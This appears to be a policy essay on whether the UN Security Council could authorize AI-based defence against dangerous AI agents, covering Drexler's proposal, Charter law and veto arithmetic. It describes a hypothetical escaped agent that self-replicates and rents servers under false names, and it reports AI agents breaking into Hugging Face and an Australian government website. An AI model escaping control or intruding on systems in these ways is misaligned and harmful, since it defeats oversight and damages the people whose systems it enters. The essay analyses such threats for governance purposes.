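# The UN Security Council as a Model for Authorizing AI-Based Defence

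## The Security Council and the idea of AI stabilization

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states that can impose sanctions and authorize military force. By joining the United Nations (UN), almost every government has promised to carry out the Council's decisions. No other institution has comparable authority over the use of force, so the Council is a natural model, or a cautionary example, for anyone designing a way to authorize action against a new cross-border danger.

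Some writers on AI safety expect that people will build AI agents (systems that pursue goals of their own) capable enough to escape control or to help a hostile user do enormous harm. Some also expect AI to provide the remedy. Highly capable AI services (AI systems that each perform bounded tasks for people) could detect and block dangerous agents and hostile users, so that no one can overturn world security by force. This defensive use of AI is called AI stabilization. Whoever runs such a defence will sometimes have to act against people, firms and governments that have not agreed to it, so someone must have the right to order such action and the right to stop it.

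### Drexler's prepared world

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, makes a detailed case for AI stabilization. Research groups build systems that translate, recognize images or design things, and increasingly systems that help build the next ones. K. Eric Drexler argued that this process could reach a superhuman level at almost any task without anyone making an all-purpose agent. Much of the earlier writing on AI risk had instead pictured a single agent that improves itself until it outmatches everyone else, which he thought fitted actual AI development badly. If he is right, powerful services can exist before the first truly dangerous agent does, and the world could use the interval to prepare.

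Preparation matters because dominance is relative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have, in hacking or strategic planning for instance, and had defined them so that at most one agent could hold a given superpower at a time: its abilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler drew the consequence that an agent able to take over an unprepared world might get nowhere in a world that already had similar abilities and had turned them to defence. He pointed to operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees, which a hacker cannot break however clever the hacker is. (Such a proof covers the software, of course, and not the people who hold the passwords.)

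Drexler hoped for "impartial, genuinely defensive security services" that would protect everyone's physical security without threatening anyone. States today defend themselves largely with weapons that can also attack, and deterrence depends on that. One state's precautions therefore alarm its neighbours, who arm in turn, a problem known in international relations as the security dilemma. Drexler described four steps towards services that would avoid it.

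1. Design contests. AI systems playing attackers invent threats, and AI systems playing defenders look for ways to block them with a wide margin of safety. The organizers can tilt the simulations, giving attackers favourable physical assumptions while giving defenders far greater resources, to find out what a secure defence would need.
2. Early deployment. The defenders build and install the services that survived the contests, with more computing power and equipment than they expect to need, before the threats appear.
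3. Surveillance. The services collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of actors who might be untrustworthy.
4. Protective measures. The services forestall threats as they arise. Crude measures might demand drastic interventions or tight limits on what people may own, while Drexler presumed that better-designed ones could be milder.

The scheme has the advantage of not requiring a solution to the problem of giving a general-purpose agent the right values, since people would use AI to design and run security policies rather than hand the world over to an agent. But it also assumes what Drexler called "unopposed preparation", and the third step makes opposition likely. Somebody has to decide which actors count as untrustworthy, and the surveillance has to reach into countries whose governments do not want it. A government that expects to be watched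 has a reason to obstruct the preparations early, while obstruction still works.

Drexler openly set such political questions aside. He acknowledged that his abstract sketch raised questions about security policy, physical enforcement, constitutional order and how different frameworks of law might coexist. He did not say who would direct the services. His technical model does not settle this, because he held that it fits both concentrated and dispersed control. In his account, governments might favour central control of strong capabilities, or might divide complementary capabilities among several organizations so that each depends on the others and can see what they do. He also allowed that accelerating progress could leave one group far ahead. Its rivals would then have only that group's word that the services were impartial.

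The proposal still differs from a "pivotal act", AI safety researchers' term for a single decisive action, usually by one AI developer or its system, meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The usual example is an AI system that destroys the specialized chips other AI systems run on. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any event that decisively improves humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that preventing every rival system takes a great deal of power, so anything able to do it can't be safe merely by being weak. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts this premise and argues that the danger is a reason not to encourage any single actor to try.

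Drexler had related objections to global control by one AI agent, even one with good values. He argued that people could not agree on a definition of human values, that they would not trust any system to optimize the world, and that an attempt to take control would provoke powerful actors to strike first. A developer who performs a pivotal act decides who has authority simply by acting. Under AI stabilization, an institution could make that decision instead, but it would have to actually do so. A lone defender that enters other people's computers whenever it sees fit would gradually be carrying out something close to a pivotal act.

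### What the Council may do

The Security Council's authority comes from the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. Elected members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. Under Article 24, the Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security and acts on behalf of all UN members. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including those on which they had no vote.

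Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter leaves two main exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with others, if an armed attack occurs, until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. It must report what it does to the Council at once. Otherwise, a state needs the Council's authorization to use force. A state under attack initially decides for itself whether to fight back, while authorization requires a collective vote.

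For authorization the Council works through Chapter VII of the Charter, the part under which it can impose sanctions and authorize force.

- Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
- Under Article 41 it may then order measures short of armed force. The examples in the text include cutting economic relations, transport links, and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication".
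- Under Article 42 it may turn to air, sea or land forces if it considers that the milder measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate.

Article 42 lets the Council authorize force against a fast-moving danger without first trying sanctions, if members judge that sanctions would fail. After making its finding and before deciding how to respond, the Council can also use Article 40 to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, to keep the situation from getting worse.

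Once the Security Council has found a threat and ordered enforcement under Chapter VII, a government has no legal basis for objecting that computers inside its borders are its own business. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it exempts Chapter VII enforcement measures. This exemption ought to interest designers of AI stabilization more than any other feature of the Council, because no alliance or group of companies can obtain the same right to intervene by agreement among its own members.

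The model fits less well on timing. The Chapter VII sequence starts with a particular danger on which the Council can vote, whereas Drexler wanted defences in place before one had appeared. Article 26 comes nearest to his idea of preparation because it makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments and submitting them to the UN's members. Governments would still have to accept any such plan.

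### Why five states have a veto

The Council is an attempt at collective security. Unlike an ordinary alliance, which protects its members against outsiders, a collective security arrangement commits all members to act together against any state that breaks the peace, including one of their own. The idea appeared earlier in the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), the UN's predecessor, whose Article 11 made any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League". The UN Charter lists "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace among the organization's purposes, and UN members promise not to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action.

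A promise of this kind needs a rule for deciding when it must be kept. Article 5 of the League of Nations Covenant generally required decisions to have the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. The governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference recalled in a statement that, for most disputes, unanimity had included the votes of the parties themselves. A government accused of wrongdoing could therefore block an investigation of its own conduct.

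Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a replacement at Yalta in February 1945. Under the protocol, printed in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, any seven members of the planned eleven-member Council could decide procedural matters. Other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase is the origin of the veto, which lets a permanent member defeat a substantive draft by voting against it, even when the draft has the votes it needs (nine, since the Council grew to fifteen). According to Time's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future*, Stalin had insisted throughout that a great power must be able to block action against itself or against any other country accused of aggression. The formula met this demand for enforcement action, since it required a party to a dispute to abstain only in decisions about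 peaceful settlement.

Smaller countries opposed the formula at the San Francisco conference that spring. Some argued that it violated the sovereign equality of states, and others that naming permanent members in the Charter would leave the UN unable to adapt as power shifted. The great powers also disagreed about what the veto covered. On 4 June 1945, the Australian delegates Forde and Evatt cabled home that the Soviet government read it as covering even the discussion of a dispute (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945). In their joint statement, the sponsors rejected that reading and agreed that no single member could prevent the Council from considering a dispute or hearing the parties.

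However, the sponsors kept a broad veto over steps beyond discussion. An investigation may aggravate a situation, or produce a finding that obliges the Council to take further steps, which may lead to enforcement. The sponsors called this a chain of events and wanted the permanent members to be unanimous from its beginning, because the Council could withdraw later only at the risk of failing in its duty. A formal investigation of a dangerous AI system would raise the same worry, because a government that fears where the inquiry may lead has a motive to stop it at the start.

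The sponsors' main defence of the veto, in the same United Nations record, was that the permanent members would carry the primary burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to take on an obligation to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had opposed. They added that they were claiming no new right, since permanent members of the League's council had always been able to block decisions. That was accurate but somewhat lawyerly, because the great powers were keeping a right that everyone else was losing. Their better point was that they could not act alone either. Decisions required seven votes, so the five permanent members needed at least two others, and five of the six non-permanent members could together defeat a proposal.

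Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by a research organization that follows the Council's work, gives two further reasons for the veto. The League had faltered without American participation, and the veto gave powerful states a stake in the new organization. It also let them restrain one another, which could prevent a collective action from turning into a war between them. These states left the others little choice. The American senator Tom Connally told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up his own copy of the draft to make the point. Permanent members had used the veto 320 times by the end of 2025.

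These reasons do not apply equally well to AI. The argument from burden justified a veto for the states whose armed forces would do the enforcement. In AI stabilization, the burden would fall on whoever owns the capable services, possibly a company, and companies have no seat on the Council. The argument from restraint applies almost unchanged, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and an uninvited operation on computers in one of them could start a worse crisis than the one it was meant to end.

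### The test case

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. It copies itself from machine to machine and rents server space under false names. Specialists agree that nobody commands it but differ on what it will do next. Copies are running in three countries: a permanent member of the Security Council, a close ally of a permanent member, and a state with no permanent member to protect it. A defender has AI services that could disable the agent, but only by entering servers in those countries without permission.

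None of the three governments has attacked anyone or, as far as anyone knows, helped the agent. Other customers also keep data on the same servers. The defender has to remove every copy of the agent, because a single surviving copy can produce new ones. In many conventional crises, partial enforcement does some good. For example, an arms embargo on one country can help even if another country escapes it. Here, clearing the servers in only one or two of the countries might do little more than delay the agent.

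The Yalta bargain gives the three countries very unequal positions. Since the duty to abstain applies only to peaceful settlement, the permanent member can vote on enforcement in its own territory and can defeat it. The ally can hope that its patron will do the same on its behalf. The unprotected state has no comparable defence, although the agent on its servers runs the same code. Whether the defender acts through the Council or through some new institution, someone will have to decide:

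1. whether the agent is dangerous enough to justify acting against a host government's wishes, and whose evidence counts;
2. whether something milder would do, such as asking the hosts to switch the machines off or ordering the servers' network connections cut;
3. whether the defender may enter the servers in all three countries, and whether each host has a vote, a veto or only a hearing;
4. who operates the AI services, and who can order the operators to stop;
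5. what the services may read, alter or delete, including data that belongs to people with no connection to the agent;
6. when the permission ends, and who confirms that the last copy has gone;
7. what the defender may do if the answer is no, including whether it may claim self-defence.

An AI agent can keep copying itself while governments argue. But under Chapter VII, governments cannot start with a defensive operation, however urgent it looks to the defender, because the Security Council can order enforcement only after finding a threat to the peace.

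## Deciding that an AI system threatens the peace

Under Article 39, the Council can find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. A breach generally means that armed forces are already fighting, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. To find aggression, the Council also has to say who is to blame, which it has nearly always avoided. A threat to the peace requires neither fighting nor a culprit. The Council makes this finding far more often than the others, and it is the natural one for an escaped AI agent.

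The Council normally decides whether a threat exists and what to do about it in a single vote. Members negotiate one draft resolution and vote on the whole text. In a sentence near the beginning, the Council usually determines that some situation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and in later paragraphs it orders or authorizes measures. Governments therefore have a reason to deny or exaggerate the threat, depending on whether they oppose or want the measures.

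### What counts as a threat

The drafters of the Charter deliberately left "threat to the peace" undefined. At San Francisco, Bolivia and the Philippines wanted to list acts that would automatically count as aggression. The committee on enforcement refused, and its French rapporteur, Joseph Paul-Boncour, recorded its reasons. Methods of warfare were changing too quickly for a complete list. The Council would tend to take unlisted acts less seriously, and an aggressor could plan around the list. Automatic action on listed acts might also bring enforcement too early. The committee left the whole decision to the Council, for threats as well as for aggression. In 1974 the General Assembly defined aggression but allowed the Council to depart from the definition. The UN has never adopted a definition of a threat to the peace.

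Paul-Boncour's reasons apply at least as well to AI, since a list of dangerous capabilities would go out of date faster than a list of weapons. But without a list, no government or company can know in advance what the Council will treat as a threat.

During the Cold War the Council rarely found that a situation threatened the peace. In January 1992 its members met at the level of heads of state and government and declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace. Four later resolutions applied the term to situations well beyond attacks by states.

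| Resolution | What the Council called a threat | What it did about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism | Ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter |
| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them | Ordered every state to keep such weapons from non-state actors through its own laws and controls |
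| 1816 (2008) | The situation in Somalia, which piracy was making worse | Let cooperating states pursue pirates into Somali waters for six months |
| 2177 (2014) | The extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa | Called for aid and for an end to general travel bans, without invoking Chapter VII |

In resolutions 1373 and 1540 the Council treated a whole category of danger as a threat and gave every government lasting duties to prevent it. Critics said the Council was legislating. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected in 2004 that a body of fifteen states did not represent the rest, but it still voted for resolution 1540.

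Resolution 1540 is the most useful precedent for AI stabilization because the Council ordered precautions against nuclear terrorism before any group had carried it out, and Drexler's scheme requires similarly early action. The resolution defined a non-state actor as any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority. A lawyer could argue that this definition covers an AI agent with no commander, but that would make little difference because the resolution imposes its duties on governments.

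The other two resolutions are less helpful. In 2008 the Council tied piracy to the collapse of order in Somalia, which it had treated as a threat for years, rather than calling piracy a threat in itself. If an agent spread through stable countries, the Council would have no such crisis to tie it to. Ebola looks closer to the case of an escaped agent, because the virus had no commander or intentions and was reproducing in several countries at once. However, the worst-affected governments had asked for help, so the Council did not have to impose anything on them.

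Members can also refuse to interpret "threat to the peace" broadly. In January 2007 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on repression in Myanmar, arguing that the situation there did not threaten international peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, so it could not be used to prove them wrong.

### What courts can review

No court has a general power to review the Council's findings. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, came close to addressing whether it could review them in a dispute over the Lockerbie bombing, which destroyed an American airliner over Scotland in 1988 and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on aviation security allowed it to try its own citizens at home, and took the dispute to the court in March 1992.

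The Council adopted resolution 748 three days after the hearings on Libya's request for interim protection ended. It determined that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism through concrete actions and to respond fully to earlier demands threatened the peace, and it imposed sanctions. The court then rejected Libya's request by eleven votes to five, reasoning that under Article 103 of the Charter, the duty to carry out the Council's decisions prevails over other treaties. In 1998 the court held that it had jurisdiction over the dispute, so it could still have ruled on the resolution's effect, but the parties ended the case by agreement in 2003 before it did.

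Judges at the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia did consider the issue in 1995, when a defendant argued that the Council had no power to create their court. They called a threat to the peace more of a political concept than a legal one, but said that the Council must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. They then upheld the Council's decision. (A different answer would have abolished the tribunal.)

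Courts have more influence over how governments carry out the Council's orders. In October 2001 a Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the European Union (EU) froze his assets as the Council required. Nobody had shown him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had no chance to answer the accusations. The judges stressed that they were reviewing an EU law, not the Council's resolution. The Council's committee removed him from its list in 2012, and the court ruled in his favour again in 2013, nearly twelve years after the original freeze.

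If a defender deleted a firm's data on the Council's authority, the firm might win a similar case, but also years too late to recover the data. Because review is weak and slow, the quality of a finding depends mostly on the evidence members see before they vote.

### Where the evidence comes from

The Council has no intelligence service of its own. The Secretary-General can bring a danger to its attention, panels of experts monitor its sanctions, and nuclear inspectors can report a state to it. On urgent and secret matters, it depends largely on what governments choose to show it.

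The best-known failure came on 5 February 2003, when the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and still trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. He assured members that solid sources backed every statement. The main source for the laboratories was an Iraqi defector who had been questioned by German intelligence and later admitted making the story up. After the invasion that March, American investigators searched Iraq and found no stockpiles.

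Many members had doubted Powell, but they could not check an intercept or interview an unnamed defector. The one independent source was the UN inspection team in Iraq. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Council nine days after Powell's presentation that the movements in one set of photographs could just as easily have been routine. Blix could say this because his inspectors had been to the site. The Council never endorsed Powell's case, though it could not refute it.

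False evidence also makes later warnings less credible. In February 2022 Antony Blinken, one of Powell's successors, told the Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. He acknowledged that earlier American intelligence had sometimes been wrong. Russia denied this plan and invaded a week later.

An AI incident adds the difficulty of finding out whose system is responsible. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July and Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents was the likely source, four days after the disclosure and nine after the attack began. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which records a somewhat longer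 attack of about 17,600 actions over five days.

The Council can vote faster than that. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day and the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day, because nobody doubted the essential facts. If Hugging Face had been a government ministry in a country with a hostile neighbour, the neighbour could have been blamed within four days.

The four days are probably also shorter than usual, because the agents' developer was a large company that could examine its own systems and told the public what it had found. Another case took much longer to reach the public. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. Australia's prime minister announced the breach on 23 September.

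The Council can make a finding under Article 39 without knowing who is responsible, as it did with Ebola, but it still needs to know whom to give orders to. Between 16 and 20 July, a useful order would have required OpenAI to contain its agents, but the Council would not have known to address it to the United States.

### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has held formal meetings on AI every year since 2023. Britain convened the first in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, which Blinken chaired.

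Albania and the United Arab Emirates also organized an informal session for members on AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In September 2025 South Korea's president chaired an open debate. At the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

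Much of this discussion treated AI as a tool that governments or criminals might misuse. On 23 September 2026 France convened the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This resembles the reasoning behind resolution 1540, and it covers hostile users better than an agent that nobody commands.

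Four outside speakers briefed the members, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what each wanted.

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what advanced systems can do and how risky they are. He also wanted a fast and accurate way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share warnings.
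- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common tests for misuse and loss of control, ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter to global security.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent has done. He also argued for open-source tools, because he saw the greatest danger in an imbalance of AI power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.
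- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, called for a shared definition of an AI incident, a common reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Amodei said the risks were serious enough for the Council, not only for economy or technology ministries. But these proposals mostly concern testing, standards and notification, and governments could adopt them without a finding under Article 39. They would matter more before such a finding, because they would give the Council better evidence than one member's word. Delangue's traces would have been especially useful in July. He also gave the Council a small example of AI-based defence. The Indian Express reports that his company used a Chinese model to help fight off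 OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions.

The United States rejected any new international authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not drift towards global governance, and wanted the Council to focus on sharing practices that help countries build their own capacity.

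China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and promoted his government's global AI governance initiative. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a technological monopoly, which dpa-AFX took as a reference to the United States. China is therefore more open to international rules, though not necessarily to rules that an American-led defender would enforce.

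The other permanent members were divided as well. The French foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism to govern AI, while the British foreign minister wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and the companies transparent. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should rest on consensus among governments, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia and the United States therefore both wanted national governments to keep control of AI.

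The September meeting ended without an agreement. Arab News reports that the United States and China were separately discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal. The deal could speed up warnings between the two leading AI powers, but it gives the other thirteen Council members no right to see them.

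By late November 2026 the Council had adopted no resolution treating an AI system as a threat to the peace. It had come closest with a unanimous resolution, drafted by Greece, on the use of digital technology to harm children in armed conflicts. Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعتمد قرارا لحماية الأطفال في النزاعات المسلحة* reports that the talks took months, partly because members disagreed about how far the resolution should extend to technology and how to cooperate with technology companies. If a cause as uncontroversial as protecting children takes months, a resolution on dangerous AI agents would probably take longer unless an emergency forced members to agree sooner.

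On 24 November Latvia convened another debate, on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, at which Guterres warned of an "uncontrolled race" over AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, was also divided. That week one of its committees approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42.

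*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, from the Center on International Cooperation, identifies five practical gaps behind this record.

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
2. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI creates a risk.
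4. Nobody has properly worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39.
5. The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as conflict prevention, peace operations and monitoring sanctions.

The researchers think that the permanent members are too divided to create a special body for AI. They recommend regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups, and they say that the Council mainly lacks the will to adapt its machinery, rather than the machinery itself. This seems right about expertise, since the Council could arrange regular briefings from the UN's scientific panel, which published an account of the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened in September. It is less convincing about attribution, because much of the evidence about an AI agent is likely to be in a company's logs, which the Council can get only if a government makes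 the company hand them over.

### The finding in the test case

Before acting on the copies in the three countries, members would have to agree on what the threat was. They could name the agent, as they named the Ebola outbreak, which would cover all three countries at once without accusing any of their governments. They could instead follow the Libyan precedent and find that a host government threatens the peace by refusing to clear its servers. That would require proof, for each country, that the government knew about the copies and could have removed them. A permanent member would be very unlikely to vote for such a finding about itself. Naming the agent is clearly better, although the resolution would then have to specify who must do what.

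The evidence would need to show that copies of the agent were running where the defender said they were, and that they could do serious harm across borders. The Council could still find a threat to the peace even though the specialists disagree about what the agent will do next, because in resolution 1540 it acted against harm that was only possible. But their disagreement would give a reluctant host a respectable reason to ask for more time.

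Much of the evidence would come from the defender, which would be asking for permission to act, as Powell was. Unlike Iraqi weapons laboratories, software can be copied, so a defender that had captured a working copy of the agent could let experts from several countries test it independently. But a government might keep its copy and use it. Sharing traces, as Delangue proposed, would be safer, but traces record what an agent has done and can miss much of what it is able to do.

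The Council could also do part of this work before any agent escaped. In a resolution modelled on 1540, it could determine that AI agents running outside human control threaten the peace, and require governments to make server operators keep logs, check their customers and report suspicious activity. Members would then have more evidence in a crisis and less to argue about. The American and Russian statements of September 2026 make even this unlikely for now. But because a general rule would single out no country, the permanent member in the test case might accept one before a crisis and still vote against a later finding about the agent on its own servers.

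## The veto: rules, arithmetic and record

Because the Council normally finds a threat and orders measures in one resolution, a single vote decides both. Article 27 of the Charter sets the voting rules. Any nine of the fifteen members can decide procedural matters, such as adding a subject to the agenda or inviting an expert to speak. Under Article 27(3), every other decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member.

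### How a vote works

Two votes on 30 October 2026 illustrate the rule. Britain proposed extending the UN mission in Libya for a year. Russia had reservations but abstained, as did Greece, and the resolution passed with 13 votes, according to UA.News' *Russia blocks US resolution on Western Sahara*. The United States proposed a resolution backing Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony whose independence movement wants a referendum. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia voted against and defeated it. China, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to ABC Color's *Rusia veta la resolución de EE.UU. para renovar la misión* (2026).

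Russia's own draft on Western Sahara got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, which did not count as a veto because the draft was far short of the nine votes it needed to pass, as Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) explains.

A permanent member can abstain to show that it dislikes a resolution without blocking it. Article 27(3) does not obviously permit this, because it requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", and a state that abstains has not concurred. But the Council has passed resolutions despite such abstentions since its first years, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. China often abstains. Between 2016 and 2025 it did so on several drafts that Russia alone vetoed, including ones on Mali, Yemen and climate change.

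Members sometimes disagree about whether a matter is procedural. The great powers' joint statement of 1945 made that decision subject to the veto too, so a permanent member could first veto treating a matter as procedural and then veto the matter itself. This "double veto" fell out of use after the 1950s.

The Yalta formula limited the duty of a party to a dispute to abstain to matters of peaceful settlement, so the duty covers decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter and similar decisions about regional arrangements. Security Council Report describes how compliance declined. Members observed the duty eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found sixteen failures to do so between 1952 and 1990. Argentina stood aside in 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion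 of Ukraine, and Norway, then an elected member, said Russia should have abstained.

A government that wants to vote can usually find an argument for doing so. The Charter does not define a "party to a dispute", and it distinguishes disputes from "situations", which may have no parties. Drafters also often leave out which chapter a resolution comes under, sometimes on purpose, because vagueness helps members agree. In 2024 UN members jointly called for full respect for Article 27(3). Nine speakers from outside the Council repeated the call at a Council debate in November 2025, but no Council member did.

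### What the rule does to the odds

Suppose that each of the fifteen members votes yes or no with equal probability and that nobody abstains. There are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible combinations of votes. A draft passes only if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The elected members have 1,024 possible combinations, of which 176 contain three or fewer yes votes. That leaves 848 winning combinations, or 2.6% of the total. If any nine yes votes were enough, 9,949 combinations would win, or 30.4%. The veto therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the combinations that would otherwise pass a draft.

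The same model can be used to measure each member's influence. A member's vote is decisive when the draft would pass with its yes and fail with its no. A permanent member's vote is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 ways in which the other fourteen members can vote. An elected member's vote is decisive in only 84, because all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members must vote yes. On this measure, a permanent member has about ten times the influence of an elected one. But if seven of the ten elected members withhold their support, a draft fails even when all five permanent members want it.

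The veto blocks a smaller share of otherwise successful drafts when members can abstain. If every member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, a draft passes about 1.0% of the time under the Council's rule and 3.1% of the time if any nine yes votes suffice. The veto therefore removes about two-thirds of the winning combinations, compared with nine-tenths when members can only vote yes or no. Fewer drafts pass overall when members can abstain, because abstentions don't count towards the nine votes.

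The number of veto holders also matters. If each of *n* holders independently goes along with a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that none of them vetoes it is *p<sup>n</sup>*. At *p* = 0.9, that chance is 81% with two holders, 59% with five and 48% with seven. Five holders would each have to go along about 96% of the time to match two holders at 90%. Some governments have proposed giving more states a veto to make the Council fairer, but this would make it harder for the Council to act unless the new holders nearly always agreed with the old ones.

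These figures show the effect of the voting rule and are not forecasts. Governments do not vote at random, sponsors rewrite drafts to win votes, and, most importantly, real votes are correlated. If the permanent members always voted the same way, the chance of agreement would stay at 90% however many of them there were. China has cast all its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia, so its veto has added little to the number of drafts that fail. France and Britain have not used theirs since December 1989. In recent decades the Council has behaved as if it had two or three veto holders, and Russia and the United States have been the most active.

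### The record since 1946

Permanent members have cast 323 vetoes that can be attributed to a particular state, assuming the only vetoes in 2026 were on the three occasions described below.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Of these, against new UN members | Vetoes in 2026 | Total | Most recent veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | 51 | 3 | 158 | October 2026 |
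| United States | 94 | 7 | 0 | 94 | September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | December 1989 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 2 | 23 | September 2026 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 | December 1989 |
| Total | 318 | 60 | 5 | 323 | |

Published veto totals differ slightly. Security Council Report gives 320 vetoes on 264 proposals to the end of 2025. Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, give 318 on the same 264 in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (2025). The higher total includes two vetoes cast in private votes on choosing a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The official communiqués did not name the states responsible, but the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged casting them.

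SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), on the handbook's companion website, also gives a total of 320, as of April 2026. Here, though, the figure consists of the 318 attributed vetoes and two more cast that month. Three more vetoes in September and October bring the attributed total to 323, or 325 with the two from the private votes, on 267 proposals. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, is shorter, partly because it omits vetoes of amendments in December 2023 and February 2025.

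Some vetoes had little to do with peace and security. Sixty of them kept countries from joining the UN, and the Soviet Union cast most of these between 1946 and 1961, sometimes vetoing the same applicant repeatedly. It vetoed Japan, Italy and Ireland, among others, because it believed Western governments were unfairly keeping out socialist states. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other member, most often to protect Israel.

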